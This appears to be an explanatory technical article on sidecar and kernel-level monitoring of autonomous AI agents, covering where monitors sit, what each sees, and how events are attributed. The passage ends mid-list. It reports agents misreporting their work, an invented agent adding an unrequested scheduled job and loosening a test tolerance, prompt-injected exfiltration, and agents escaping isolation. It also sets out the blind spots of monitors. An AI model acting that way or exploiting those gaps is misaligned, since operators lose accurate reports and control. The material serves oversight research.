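# Sidecar monitoring of autonomous agents

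## Agents, monitors and the sidecar arrangement

A sidecar monitor is a separate program that runs beside an autonomous AI agent and records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. The layout comes from server engineering, where a small helper program often runs next to a main one on the same machine, and its use on agents is recent. Agents now edit files, run commands and send email for long stretches with nobody watching, and the person who set the task usually comes back to a short summary. With a monitor, that person can check the summary against a separate record.

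### The agent and the machine beneath it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model produces only text. A program around it, the harness (which some writers call the scaffold, framework or runtime), does everything else. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to run it with, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

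In an invented example, an operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a directory of invoicing software. (A test is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right answer.) The agent runs the tests and finds an invoice total that is off by a cent. It edits `rounding.py`, `invoice.py` and `settings.toml`, then runs the tests again, and they pass. It then sets the machine's scheduler to delete old test output at two every morning. This nightly job is harmless, but nobody asked for it. In its closing message, the agent reports the repair and the passing tests but doesn't mention the job.

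A process is a running program. The harness is one process, and most commands it runs become separate processes. A process cannot write to the disk or open a network connection by itself. It has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and determines what each process may use. On Linux, `openat2` opens a file, `execve` starts a program and `connect` opens a connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an order to find and fix a bug can turn into a long run of system calls as the agent's processes open source files, start a compiler and start the tests.

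The model requests a tool from the harness at one layer, and the process requests a file from the kernel at another. Pirch and colleagues base their paper on this analogy, treating the harness as the kernel and tools as system calls. For record-keeping, the difference between the layers matters more than the similarity. A single tool call, such as "run the tests", can set off thousands of system calls, and the harness may observe only the tool call and the text that comes back.

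An event is one occurrence that a monitor observes, such as a file write, a process start or a network connection. A trace is the monitor's ordered record of events.

### Two containers on one machine

A container is a process or group of processes that the kernel partly isolates from the rest of the machine. It has its own view of the files and the network, and usually a limit on memory and processor time. Containers on the same machine normally share one kernel.

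Burns and Oppenheimer gave an early description of the sidecar pattern in *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems* (2016). A main container does the work, and a second container on the same machine extends what it does. Burns had already outlined the idea in *The Distributed System ToolKit* (2015), a post on the Kubernetes blog. Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers across many machines, places such containers in a group called a pod and always puts the whole pod on one machine.

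The paper's first example is a log collector. A web server writes its log to the local disk, and a "logsaver" container reads the log and streams it to storage shared by the whole cluster of machines. This was a natural early use because the logsaver only needs to share a directory with the web server. Nobody has to change the server's code, and the same logsaver works with any other program that writes log files.

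How much the two containers share depends on the setup. The 2015 post lists file systems, an IP address and kernel namespaces, the separate views of files, network and processes that the kernel gives to containers. Burns's later book chapter, O'Reilly's *The Sidecar Pattern*, is more careful and says they share parts of the file system. The chapter adds that a sidecar often works without the main container's knowledge. This is hard to guarantee, though it seems ideal for a monitor.

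Each container has its own allowance of processor time, so the logsaver can run on whatever the web server leaves idle. Different teams can build and test the two containers. According to *Sidecar Containers*, in the Kubernetes documentation, an operator can start, stop and update the sidecar without touching the main container. A failure in one container also need not spread to the other. Burns and Oppenheimer note that the web server can keep serving after the logsaver has failed. For a monitor, this isolation has a drawback, because an agent whose sidecar has crashed can keep working with no record of what it does.

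A sidecar adds complexity, uses computing resources and sometimes adds network delay. Kubernetes (2025) advises engineers to prefer simpler means, such as a built-in library, unless the use case justifies a sidecar. The case for a sidecar is stronger than usual with an agent, because a logging library would run inside the harness, and the harness would again be keeping its own record.

The logsaver itself does not escape that problem. It copies what the web server wrote about itself, which protects the log against a lost disk and does nothing for its truth. A sidecar monitor has to make its own observations. In the invoice case, suppose the operator puts a sidecar beside the agent's container, mounts the project directory in both, and lets the sidecar learn of file writes and process starts from the kernel. Its trace might look like this:

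| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | process start | test runner |
| 14:02:14 | process exit | code 1 (a test failed) |
| 14:05:31 | file write | `rounding.py` |
| 14:05:58 | file write | `invoice.py` |
| 14:06:40 | file write | `settings.toml` |
| 14:07:02 | process start | test runner |
| 14:07:06 | process exit | code 0 (all tests passed) |
| 14:08:15 | process start | `crontab`, the command that edits the scheduler's list |
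| 14:08:15 | file write | the scheduler's list of jobs |

The sidecar saves these lines in a file, `trace.log`, and for convenience the operator has it keep that file in the shared directory.

### The agent's own log and an outside record

The operator now has three accounts of the afternoon: the agent's closing message, the harness's log and the sidecar's trace. The main difference between them is which system produced each one, though they also differ in detail.

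Agents' closing messages are often unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports from real coding sessions with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched on the basis of a single distinctive line. Even so, the agent did not touch every file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap.

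Neither number describes agents in general, because the first comes from developers who chose to share their sessions and the second from one kind of task. For a third measurement, from ordinary use, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share rose over time, although episodes of all kinds became rarer. The method misses any false report that the developer believed.

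Yang's and Smyth's teams caught the agents out using little more than the harness's log, which suggests that the log is useful for monitoring. Such a log can contain a lot of detail. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) counts prompts, model replies, tool calls, tool outputs, timestamps and error codes as parts of a log. If the agent claims that it ran the tests and the log shows no such call, the operator often needs no other evidence.

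The log has two weaknesses, however. The first is that it tends to stop at the tool call. Zheng and colleagues observe that one shell command is enough for an agent's activity to escape logging inside the application, because whatever the command starts runs as separate processes. If the project's own test script had set up the nightly job, the harness's log could have recorded the call to run the tests but nothing about the scheduler.

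The harness may also leave events out of its record without anyone intending harm. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this or a similar reason. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared, only 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, but every such record looks complete. The researchers noticed the gaps because they had also recorded, from outside the harness, the traffic between harness and model and the processes and files on the machine.

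They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. A language model read the source code for that audit, which is a reason for some caution, though a model from another company re-judged all sixteen and also found none.

To test whether a company's books are complete, auditors start from an outside record, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for it in the books. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this method to agents with a constructed case in which an agent's log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The log has a valid cryptographic signature, but the signature only authenticates the three entries and doesn't reveal that the fourth is missing.

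An outside record is less informative in other ways. The sidecar's trace shows that the agent changed `settings.toml` at 14:06:40, but not why. The reason, if it was recorded at all, is in the harness's log. The operator therefore wants the trace for comparison with that log, not as a replacement for it.

### Recording, alerting, blocking, investigating

"Monitoring" an agent can mean recording, alerting, blocking or later investigation. Recording means writing events down. Alerting means checking events as they arrive and telling somebody when one matches a rule or looks odd. Blocking means stopping an action before it takes effect. In a later investigation, someone who was not there tries to reconstruct what happened.

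The nightly job shows how much these differ. A recorder adds two lines to the trace. An alerting rule on new scheduled jobs would send the operator a message at 14:08, when the job already exists. To block the job, a component would have had to hold the `crontab` command until a person or a policy allowed it. An investigator may get involved three weeks later, when a colleague finds that old test output is gone.

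To block an action, a monitor must sit between the agent and whatever carries the action out. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, report that checking actions before they run and writing a protected record of each added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is little for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. Failure is a harder problem, because the operator must decide beforehand whether actions stop or go through unchecked when the blocker breaks. A sidecar that only observes avoids this choice but cannot prevent any action. Nian and colleagues add that tools that block actions at run time do not typically let anyone verify afterwards, from the record, that the agent kept to the rules.

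The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes logging from oversight. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can log events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee them in use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that an operator does not meet the oversight duty just by keeping a log.

Alerting and investigation have conflicting requirements for what to keep. Alerts are useful if they are quick and rare, while investigators want everything kept for a long time because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for the model's full inputs and outputs, including web pages it read and its reasoning, with timestamps and session identifiers. It recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an inquiry needs more time. Such logs can contain personal data, so storing them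 for a long time creates a privacy risk. A monitor that discards whatever looks harmless would serve the person on call well enough, but it would have discarded the `crontab` lines. Both alerts and investigations can use only what was recorded, so the quality of the trace is the first priority.

### Three demands on the record

The operator in the invoice case wants to use the trace to establish what the agent did, so the trace should be complete. If the sidecar had recorded only file writes in the shared directory, the trace would have ended with the change to `settings.toml` at 14:06:40. It would have missed the second test run and the `crontab` command, because both are process starts, and the scheduler's list is stored outside that directory. A reader could have taken the lack of later entries as proof that the agent left nothing else behind.

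The monitor should also not disturb the agent. An agent that lists the project directory will find `trace.log`, which exists only because of the monitor. It may read the file, try to remove it, or behave differently because of it. A sidecar that competes for the disk could slow the tests until one times out, and the agent would then try to fix a fault that the monitor had caused.

Lastly, the agent should not be able to change the record. Here it can, because the log is in a directory the agent can write to, and a command meant only to tidy up could delete it. Moving `trace.log` out of the shared directory fixes the simplest form of this problem and also hides the file from the agent. It does not make the record more complete, and monitoring more of the machine to fill the gaps adds load to the machine the agent is using.

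## Where a monitor can stand and what it sees from there

In the invoice case, the sidecar got its records of file writes and process starts from the kernel. The operator could have used six other vantage points, or places in the system where a monitor collects observations: inside the harness, on the connection to the model, in the shared directory, underneath the operating system, at the edge of the network, or in the logs of the services the agent uses. The closer a vantage point is to the harness, the easier its records usually are to interpret, but the more they depend on the harness being right.

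### In the harness and on the line to the model

A hook is a point in the harness's loop where the harness runs code supplied by the operator, typically just before and just after each tool call. The code receives the tool's name, the values the model chose, the session and, after the call, the output. When the agent edits `settings.toml`, the code can record the new text and the user request that the edit belongs to, without having to infer either.

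Hook code can pass its records straight to a sidecar, but those records still depend on the harness, which determines when the hook runs and what information it gets. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent discarded replies containing several tool calls. No tool ran in those cases, so a hook around tool calls would have had nothing to record. Like the harness's log, a hook's record also stops at the tool call.

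If the harness offers hooks, the operator can install one with a few lines of configuration. Otherwise, the operator needs the source code. Zheng and colleagues note in the documentation of their monitor AgentSight that tools of this kind need a separate integration for each application, and that a closed-source agent exposes only what its maker chose to log.

The next place a monitor can stand is between the harness and the model. Normally the harness sends its prompts to the company that hosts the model. An operator can instead give the harness the address of a proxy, a program that copies each request and reply and passes them on. A proxy would have kept the replies that SWE-agent threw away. Because the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, the proxy's copy includes the user's request, each tool call exactly as the model wrote it, and each tool output as the harness reported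 it.

A proxy cannot establish that a tool ran. If the harness returned a shortened or wrong test result, the proxy would store it like any other text. The operator also has to trust the harness to send all its model traffic through the proxy. If the agent starts a second agent that uses a different address, the second agent's conversation is missing from the record. Setting up a proxy can be as simple as changing one address, where the agent allows it. The proxy then carries every model reply, so the agent stops if the proxy does.

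### Shared files

On Linux, a program can use a kernel interface called inotify to be notified of changes in a directory. A sidecar that shares the project directory can use it without special privileges or help from the harness. Such a sidecar would have recorded each edit to `rounding.py`, `invoice.py` and `settings.toml` within moments.

However, inotify reports which file changed but not which process changed it. If the operator had `invoice.py` open in an editor that afternoon, the watcher could not have distinguished the operator's edits from the agent's. It also covers only the directories it was set up to watch. The operator therefore has to trust the kernel's reports and guess correctly in advance where the agent will work. Here that guess would have left out the scheduler's list.

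### Kernel probes and eBPF

To record every process start wherever it happens, a monitor needs to take its observations in the kernel. Developers used to do this mainly by loading a kernel module, and a bug in a module can crash the whole machine. eBPF, a facility of the Linux kernel, lets a monitor run small programs inside the kernel with much less risk. (The name comes from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", since the original version filtered network packets.) It works like this:

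1. A developer writes a short program, usually in a restricted form of the language C. A compiler turns it into bytecode, which is a list of instructions for a simple imaginary processor.
2. The monitor hands the bytecode to the kernel with the `bpf` system call. For programs that trace other processes, the kernel normally requires root, the administrator's account, or equivalent privileges.
3. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks the paths that the program could take. It rejects a program that might never finish or might read memory outside its permitted range.
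4. The kernel usually translates the bytecode into the machine's own instructions, and the monitor attaches the result to a chosen point. This can be the entry to a system call such as `execve`, most functions inside the kernel, or a function in an ordinary program.
5. Whenever a process reaches that point, the kernel runs the attached program and then carries on. The program can copy the time, the process number, the container and the name of the file into a buffer in memory.
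6. The monitor, which is itself an ordinary process outside the kernel, reads the buffer and writes the events to its trace.

At 14:08:15 in the invoice case, a shell calls `execve` to start `crontab`. The attached program copies the details to the buffer without any cooperation from the harness or the agent, and the kernel starts `crontab` as usual. AgentSight also attaches a probe to the functions that encrypt network traffic to read the messages between the harness and the model.

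The main drawback is that the monitor needs elevated privileges. According to Zheng and colleagues, live recording with AgentSight requires root and a Linux kernel of version 4.1 or later, preferably 5.0. Running the monitor in a container does not remove the requirement, because the container then needs privileged access to the host. The agent can still run as an ordinary user. In Zheng and colleagues' own evaluation, the extra processor load was below 3% for typical agent work.

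A sidecar with these privileges can observe every container on the machine, so it has to filter out those that don't belong to the agent. It also has to trust the kernel, which the agent's container shares, and a process that took control of the kernel could make the probes report false events. There is a large semantic gap between low-level kernel events and what they mean for the agent's task.

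### Below the operating system

Garfinkel and Rosenblum worked on a similar problem in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). An intrusion detector on the attacked machine can see much of what happens there, but an intruder can switch it off. A detector on the network is harder to attack but sees much less. They wanted a detector that could see most of what happens on the machine and be nearly as hard to attack as one on the network.

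Garfinkel and Rosenblum placed an intrusion detector outside the virtual machine it monitors. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs it and controls its memory, processor and devices. The hypervisor gives the detector access to the virtual machine's memory. An intruder inside the virtual machine would have to break through the hypervisor to reach the detector.

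A detector outside the virtual machine gets only raw bytes. To list the running processes, it has to know how the version of the operating system in use arranges its process list in memory. The Livewire prototype used a library built on a tool for analysing Linux crashes. One of its checks compared the processes reported by ordinary programs inside the virtual machine with those Livewire had found in memory. A difference suggested that something inside was hiding a process. The method still depends on the operating system's data structures, which an intruder who controls the kernel can alter.

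Monitoring an agent this way requires a virtual machine and a hypervisor that the operator controls, which cloud customers often don't have. A detector that reads memory every few seconds may also miss short processes. In the invoice case, the test runner takes four seconds and `crontab` takes a fraction of a second. A hypervisor can instead interrupt the machine at chosen operations, though this slows it somewhat. Vendors are also working below the level of ordinary software. NVIDIA (2026), for example, has published a reference design for continuous agent monitoring that spans software and hardware.

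### The network and the services beyond it

A network gateway is a machine or program that all outbound traffic must pass through. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict list of permitted destinations where possible and a monitored gateway for whatever access the agent needs. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

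A gateway records destinations, times and amounts of data. To record the contents of encrypted traffic, it has to decrypt them, which requires the operator to install a certificate that the agent's programs accept. The operator also has to trust the network's configuration, since a second route out would bypass the gateway. If every connection goes through the gateway, the agent's software cannot easily keep one out of the record. The gateway cannot record what the agent does on its own machine, because that produces no network traffic. In the invoice case, a gateway would have recorded a series of encrypted connections to the model's host and probably nothing else.

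It is also hard to tell agents apart at a gateway. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) gives a software company security chief's example of an AI system that is active on a virtual machine for 30 seconds. The security team may have the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it, especially if the agent existed for a single job.

The monitoring point farthest from the agent is the service it acts on, such as a mail provider, a code host or a bank. Many services keep an audit log of the requests they receive, with the account and the result. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends these logs because the receiving system, not the agent, creates them. The columnist has a commercial interest in the subject, but the reasoning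 fits Zhao's example, in which a mail gateway lists one more email than the agent's log.

Monitoring through a service's log often requires no installation, but the operator needs access to the log and a separate account for each agent. If five agents share one account, the log cannot show which of them made a request. The service also has to be honest and keep its log long enough. The column gives 90 days as a typical retention period and mentions that OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days. The log does not cover what the agent did elsewhere.

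### The invoice afternoon from seven places

The table shows which parts of the invoice case would be visible from each vantage point, assuming the agent ran `crontab` through an ordinary tool call. The service in the last row is the machine's scheduler, the only service the agent used apart from the model.

| Vantage point | Two test runs | Edits to three files | `crontab` command | Change to the scheduler's list | Closing message |
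|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | as tool calls | as tool calls | as a tool call | no | if the harness has a hook for it |
| Proxy on model traffic | as text | as text | as text | no | yes |
| Watcher on the project directory | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kernel probes on processes and files | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Virtual machine introspection | if a check falls within the run | if it also follows the disk | probably not | if it also follows the disk | no |
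| Network gateway | no | no | no | no | only as encrypted traffic |
| Log of the service | no | no | no | if the scheduler logs changes | no |

Kernel probes record everything that happened on the machine, but not the agent's closing message. The operator's complaint is that the agent set up a job and didn't mention it, and the probes can show only the first part. A proxy records both the closing message and the model's request to run `crontab`. In this case, a proxy, which is one of the vantage points nearest the agent, would have been enough to find the omission, provided the agent asked for `crontab` by name.

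### One tool call, many processes

Suppose instead that the project contains a script, `check.sh`, which deletes old output, runs the tests, compresses the report and sets up the nightly job. The agent repairs the code and calls a tool to run the script. A hook records one tool call with the command `./check.sh`, its output and an exit code of 0. A proxy stores much the same information as text. If the script prints nothing about the nightly job, neither record shows that it was set up.

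Kernel probes record at least five process starts: the shell that runs the script, `rm`, the test runner, `gzip` and `crontab`. If they also record file opens, they can produce thousands of events, because a test runner may open a file for every piece of code it loads. *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the vendor Sysdig's figure of about seven processes at the kernel for each action in the agent's log. Sysdig sells a product that monitors both, so the figure is best read as a rough indication. The ratio must also vary widely with the task, since reading one file need not start any process and building a large program can start hundreds.

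Recording more events doesn't necessarily make an agent's actions easier to understand. Someone who has only the kernel's record can see that `rm` and `crontab` ran, but can't tell whether the user wanted either.

Prompt injection is harder to detect. An attacker places text in a web page or file, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. At the kernel level, reading that file is indistinguishable from any other read. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop of more than 400 people concluded that conventional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may miss such activity. They also wanted records of the model's reasoning.

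The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Kernel events show much of what an agent is doing. Judging whether it is functioning as intended requires knowing its task, which is in the conversation that hooks and proxies record. This is the main argument for monitoring from two places at once, as Sysdig's product does with one part in the harness and another at the kernel. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, instead starts with low-level events. It tracks process trees, files and network calls, then filters and abstracts them into something closer to actions.

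Records that are more independent of the harness are usually harder to interpret, but logs kept by outside services can be an exception. A mail provider's log, for example, can record that an account sent a message to a certain address at a certain time. This log is independent of the harness and easier to understand than a kernel trace. It covers very little, but it describes what it covers in terms of the task. Distance from the agent therefore does not by itself make a record hard to read; that depends on whether the component that writes it handles emails and payments or bytes and processes.

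The US guidance seems to call for monitoring from several vantage points. Its third practice is "Monitor for Unexpected Activity", and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary, lists the model, harness, host and network as the layers to monitor. TechRadar attributes the same four layers to practice 3.2. The host layer would include the file watcher, the kernel probes and probably virtual machine introspection. Monitoring at the model layer can go deeper than a proxy does, because a company that runs its own model can also examine the model's internal activity. Service logs don't clearly belong to any of the four layers, and the TechRadar column criticises the guidance for leaving out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act.

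### Answering before an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor's position also determines whether it can stop an action. Hooks, proxies and gateways are in the path of an action and can pause it. A program in the kernel can refuse some operations, but it must decide almost at once, so it cannot wait for a person or a language model. File watchers based on inotify and monitors that read a service's log detect changes only after they happen.

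*Watcher*, a monitor for coding agents from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has both kinds of check. Its blocking monitors intercept each tool call and check it in stages. Fixed rules come first and take almost no time. If they don't settle the matter, a small model looks at the call and the user's last message. If the call is still uncertain, a larger model reads more of the session and can pass the decision to a person. Apollo says that most safe actions clear the first two stages in under two seconds and that the total overhead is typically 1–5%. Model checks are much slower than the millisecond checks that Nian and colleagues timed, but they can take context into account.

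These delays don't include the time a person takes to respond. If a rule sent every `crontab` command to the operator for approval, and the operator was away until evening, the agent would wait until then.

Watcher's trailing monitors instead read a stretch of the session at intervals and score it for nine kinds of failure, such as going beyond the task or claiming to be finished too early. They could flag the nightly job only after the agent had created it. For this job that would be soon enough, because the agent creates it at 14:08 and it first deletes something at two in the morning. Apollo Research uses a similar test to choose between the two kinds of monitor, and says an action should be blocked if it could cause irreversible harm on its own. Watcher can also intervene when a trailing score is high enough, by inserting a suggestion into the agent's context.

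According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI says a reviewing model checks its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can be long, so the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration fault. According to the company's figures in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

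OpenAI also replayed the records of an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and knew what to look for. Eighteen minutes can also be too long, because an agent can delete a directory in one second.

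Whether an agent stops when a blocking monitor breaks depends partly on the monitor's position. If a proxy breaks, the agent gets no more replies from the model and stops. If a hook breaks, the outcome depends on whether the harness treats the lack of an answer as permission. Linux's fanotify interface lets a monitor approve file access in advance, but if the monitor exits with requests still waiting, the kernel allows them and the agent can continue.

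When an after-the-fact monitor breaks, the agent normally keeps running and the record has a gap. A post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends this behaviour for agents in production. It advises holding trace data in memory, sending it in batches and never making a tool wait for the trace store. If the store is unreachable, the operator loses data but the agent stays available. That is sensible for finding bugs, but less so for an operator who needs the record as evidence. The US guidance is stricter and calls for shutdown policies that also cover monitor outages, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

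### What Kubernetes and AgentSight support today

When Burns and Oppenheimer described the sidecar pattern, Kubernetes treated a sidecar as an ordinary container in the pod, but it now has a specific feature for sidecars. According to Kubernetes' *Adopting Sidecar Containers*, the feature first appeared in version 1.28 and has been stable since 1.33, and operators can no longer turn it off. An operator lists the sidecar among the pod's init containers and sets its `restartPolicy` to `Always`. Kubernetes then starts the sidecar before the agent's container, keeps it running, and stops it only after the agent's container has stopped.

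Starting the sidecar before the agent suits a monitor, but the agent can still begin work before the monitor is ready. By default, Kubernetes counts a sidecar as started once its process is running, and a monitor may need another second or two to attach its kernel probes. The operator can close this gap by defining a startup probe, which is a test that the container must pass to count as started, and having it pass only when the monitor is ready.

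Kubernetes may also kill the sidecar before it has finished at the end of a run, if the agent's container uses up all the time allowed for an orderly shutdown. The documentation says that error codes from sidecars at this stage are normal and that outside tools should generally ignore them. But if the monitor holds events in memory, the operator shouldn't ignore such a code, because it could mean that the last part of the trace is missing.

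A sidecar can share the agent's network and directories, which is enough to run a model-traffic proxy or a file watcher. Kernel probes need additional privileges, and many organisations restrict which containers may have them.

Without those privileges, according to Zheng and colleagues, AgentSight's live view falls back on snapshots of running processes and on the session files that agents write themselves. AgentSight also relies on session files for the code editor Cursor, because its kernel probes cannot interpret Cursor's traffic. An operator may therefore see either an outside record or the agent's own log, depending on AgentSight's privileges and on the agent.

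## Connecting an agent's words to the machine's actions

An operator who records both the model traffic and the kernel's events gets two streams that don't refer to each other. Kernel events include a process number, but model replies don't. Joining the streams requires attribution, which means linking an event to the agent, session or model response that caused it.

### The semantic gap

The term "semantic gap" comes from research on virtual machines, where it refers to the difference between the bytes of memory that a detector such as Livewire reads and the processes and files its users want to know about. Livewire could interpret the bytes as processes and files because the layout of the operating system's data structures stays the same for a given version.

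For agents, the gap is between kernel events and the task. A monitor has no fixed layout for interpreting those events, because the meaning of a file write depends on a request someone made in ordinary language.

Suppose the operator runs the invoice repair twice. Both times the agent writes to `rounding.py`, `invoice.py` and `settings.toml`, and the tests then pass. In the first run, the agent corrects the rounding and sets the number of decimal places in `settings.toml`. In the second, it changes only comments in the first two files and raises the test's tolerance in `settings.toml`, so that a total off by a cent counts as correct. A trace of file names would be the same for both runs, although the agent did the task only in the first. Saving the files' contents would reveal the difference, but a reader would still need the request to judge it, because the second run would have been the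 right one if the operator had asked for a one-cent tolerance.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs in which an agent, using the same model, had to find the invented references in a bibliography and write their titles to a file. In each run, the agent wrote the answer file once and passed all nine tests. In two runs it queried scholarly databases, and in the third it also searched DuckDuckGo and Bing, which the task did not call for. This difference was visible in the commands it ran and the hosts it contacted, but not in its writes to the answer file.

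A person still had to decide whether a web search counted as a departure from the task. Two of the researchers reviewed 88 task-model pairs in which all three runs had passed, and flagged 16 for unrelated activity. When they couldn't tell from the system-level record what the agent was trying to do, they checked the agent's own log.

Rules that test one event at a time have the same problem. In a separate test by Bühler and colleagues, such rules caught 14 of 18 harmful actions and raised no false alarms in 32 other runs. All four misses were the same change to a setting in the project directory, where the agent had permission to write. That change is harmful in some tasks and normal in others. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, treats kernel monitoring as a backstop because a kernel monitor can enforce an unconditional ban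 but can't by itself make decisions that depend on the user's request or the session so far.

*ActPlane* (2026) uses the term for the same gap in the opposite direction, from a written policy to system actions. A policy such as "run tests before committing" is in ordinary language, so a program that enforces it has to determine which system actions would satisfy it.

### How AgentSight links replies to events

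AgentSight (Zheng et al., 2025) uses probes to record both the agent's words and the machine's actions, then tries to match them. Replies often arrive in fragments, so the monitor reassembles them. A filter in the kernel tracks the agent's process and its descendants and passes on only their events.

An engine outside the kernel then links events to replies using three signals:

- **Process ancestry.** The harness started a shell and the shell started `crontab`, so `crontab` belongs to the agent.
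- **Time.** The engine associates an event with a model reply if it follows the reply within a short window, which the researchers set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** If a reply contains a file name, web address or command, the engine looks for the same text in the system calls that follow.

When the agent sets up the nightly job at 14:08:15, the three signals agree. The `crontab` process descends from the harness, starts just after a reply and has arguments that appear in that reply.

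Every process in the session descends from the same harness, so ancestry identifies the agent but not the reply that led to a process. The engine has to use the time and the arguments to find the reply, and both can fail. The test runner that starts at 14:07:02 runs for four seconds, so a file it writes in its third second falls outside the window. If several agents work at once, two of them may receive replies within the same half second.

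Argument matching depends on a command's text reaching the program unchanged. If the agent runs the project's `check.sh`, the model's reply names only the script, so the `crontab` arguments inside it match nothing in the reply. The harness and the shell can also change a command before it runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined shell commands from working sessions on Windows. It found that the Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. AgentSight's probes run on Linux, where the percentage may differ. Exact text comparison can mislead on any system, however. In the same study, it classed 15 of 35 pairs of commands as changed, although the commands in each pair did the same thing and differed at most in wording.

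Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals together establish causal links definitively. That claim is too strong, because they call the method heuristic when they describe its implementation. They also don't explain how the engine chooses when the signals disagree.

In the last stage, AgentSight turns the linked trace into a structured log and prompts a second language model to review it as a security analyst would. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. The review runs in the background because it is slow and costs money. A wrong link in the log gives even a good model a wrong account of what happened.

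The researchers tried the whole system on three cases. In one, an agent building a software project followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, which the engine merged into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal. In another, the model identified an agent that kept repeating the same failing web search. In the third, six coding agents worked together, and the engine still output 3,153 events.

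Merging 521 events into 37 makes a trace much easier to read but doesn't establish that the engine put the right events together. The paper does not report how many of the links were correct.

### The nightly job at two in the morning

AgentSight should be able to link the creation of the nightly job to the reply containing the request for it. Linking the job's first run to that reply is much harder. At two the next morning, the scheduler starts a shell, which runs `rm` on the old test output. The shell descends from the scheduler, which was running before the agent started, so the kernel filter discards the shell's events as unrelated to the agent.

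Recording the whole machine would capture those events, but the time window would still not link the reply to the deletion, because the deletion came nearly twelve hours later and the window lasts half a second at most. A twelve-hour window would include nearly everything that happened on the machine overnight. The operator could instead compare the arguments, since the reply contained the deletion command. But if a colleague had scheduled the same clean-up from another account, the text would match that job equally well.

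Long delays are common when work passes through files. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 coding-agent sessions from one developer's workstation and found 24 pairs in which one session read a file last written by the other. The median gap between the write and the read was 8.8 days. The study also tested a rule that linked two sessions if one began within ten minutes of the other's end. The rule flagged seven pairs, six of them correctly, and missed the other 18.

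This test covered links between sessions, not between replies and events, and one developer's habits are a narrow basis for general conclusions. Still, ten minutes is 1,200 times as long as AgentSight's longest window.

### AgentLoupe's travelling labels

AgentLoupe also captures model traffic and kernel events, but it doesn't match them afterwards. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, instead have the kernel attach a label to whatever an interaction with the model sets in motion. The label is a number, which then passes from one process or file to the next. In the invoice case it would work like this:

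1. Probes on the encryption functions scan the traffic for keywords that mark a message to a model. When they recognise a new, independent prompt, they give it a fresh number, say 31, and assign the number to the part of the harness that sent it.
2. Any process that the harness then starts inherits the number. At 14:08, the shell and `crontab` both carry 31.
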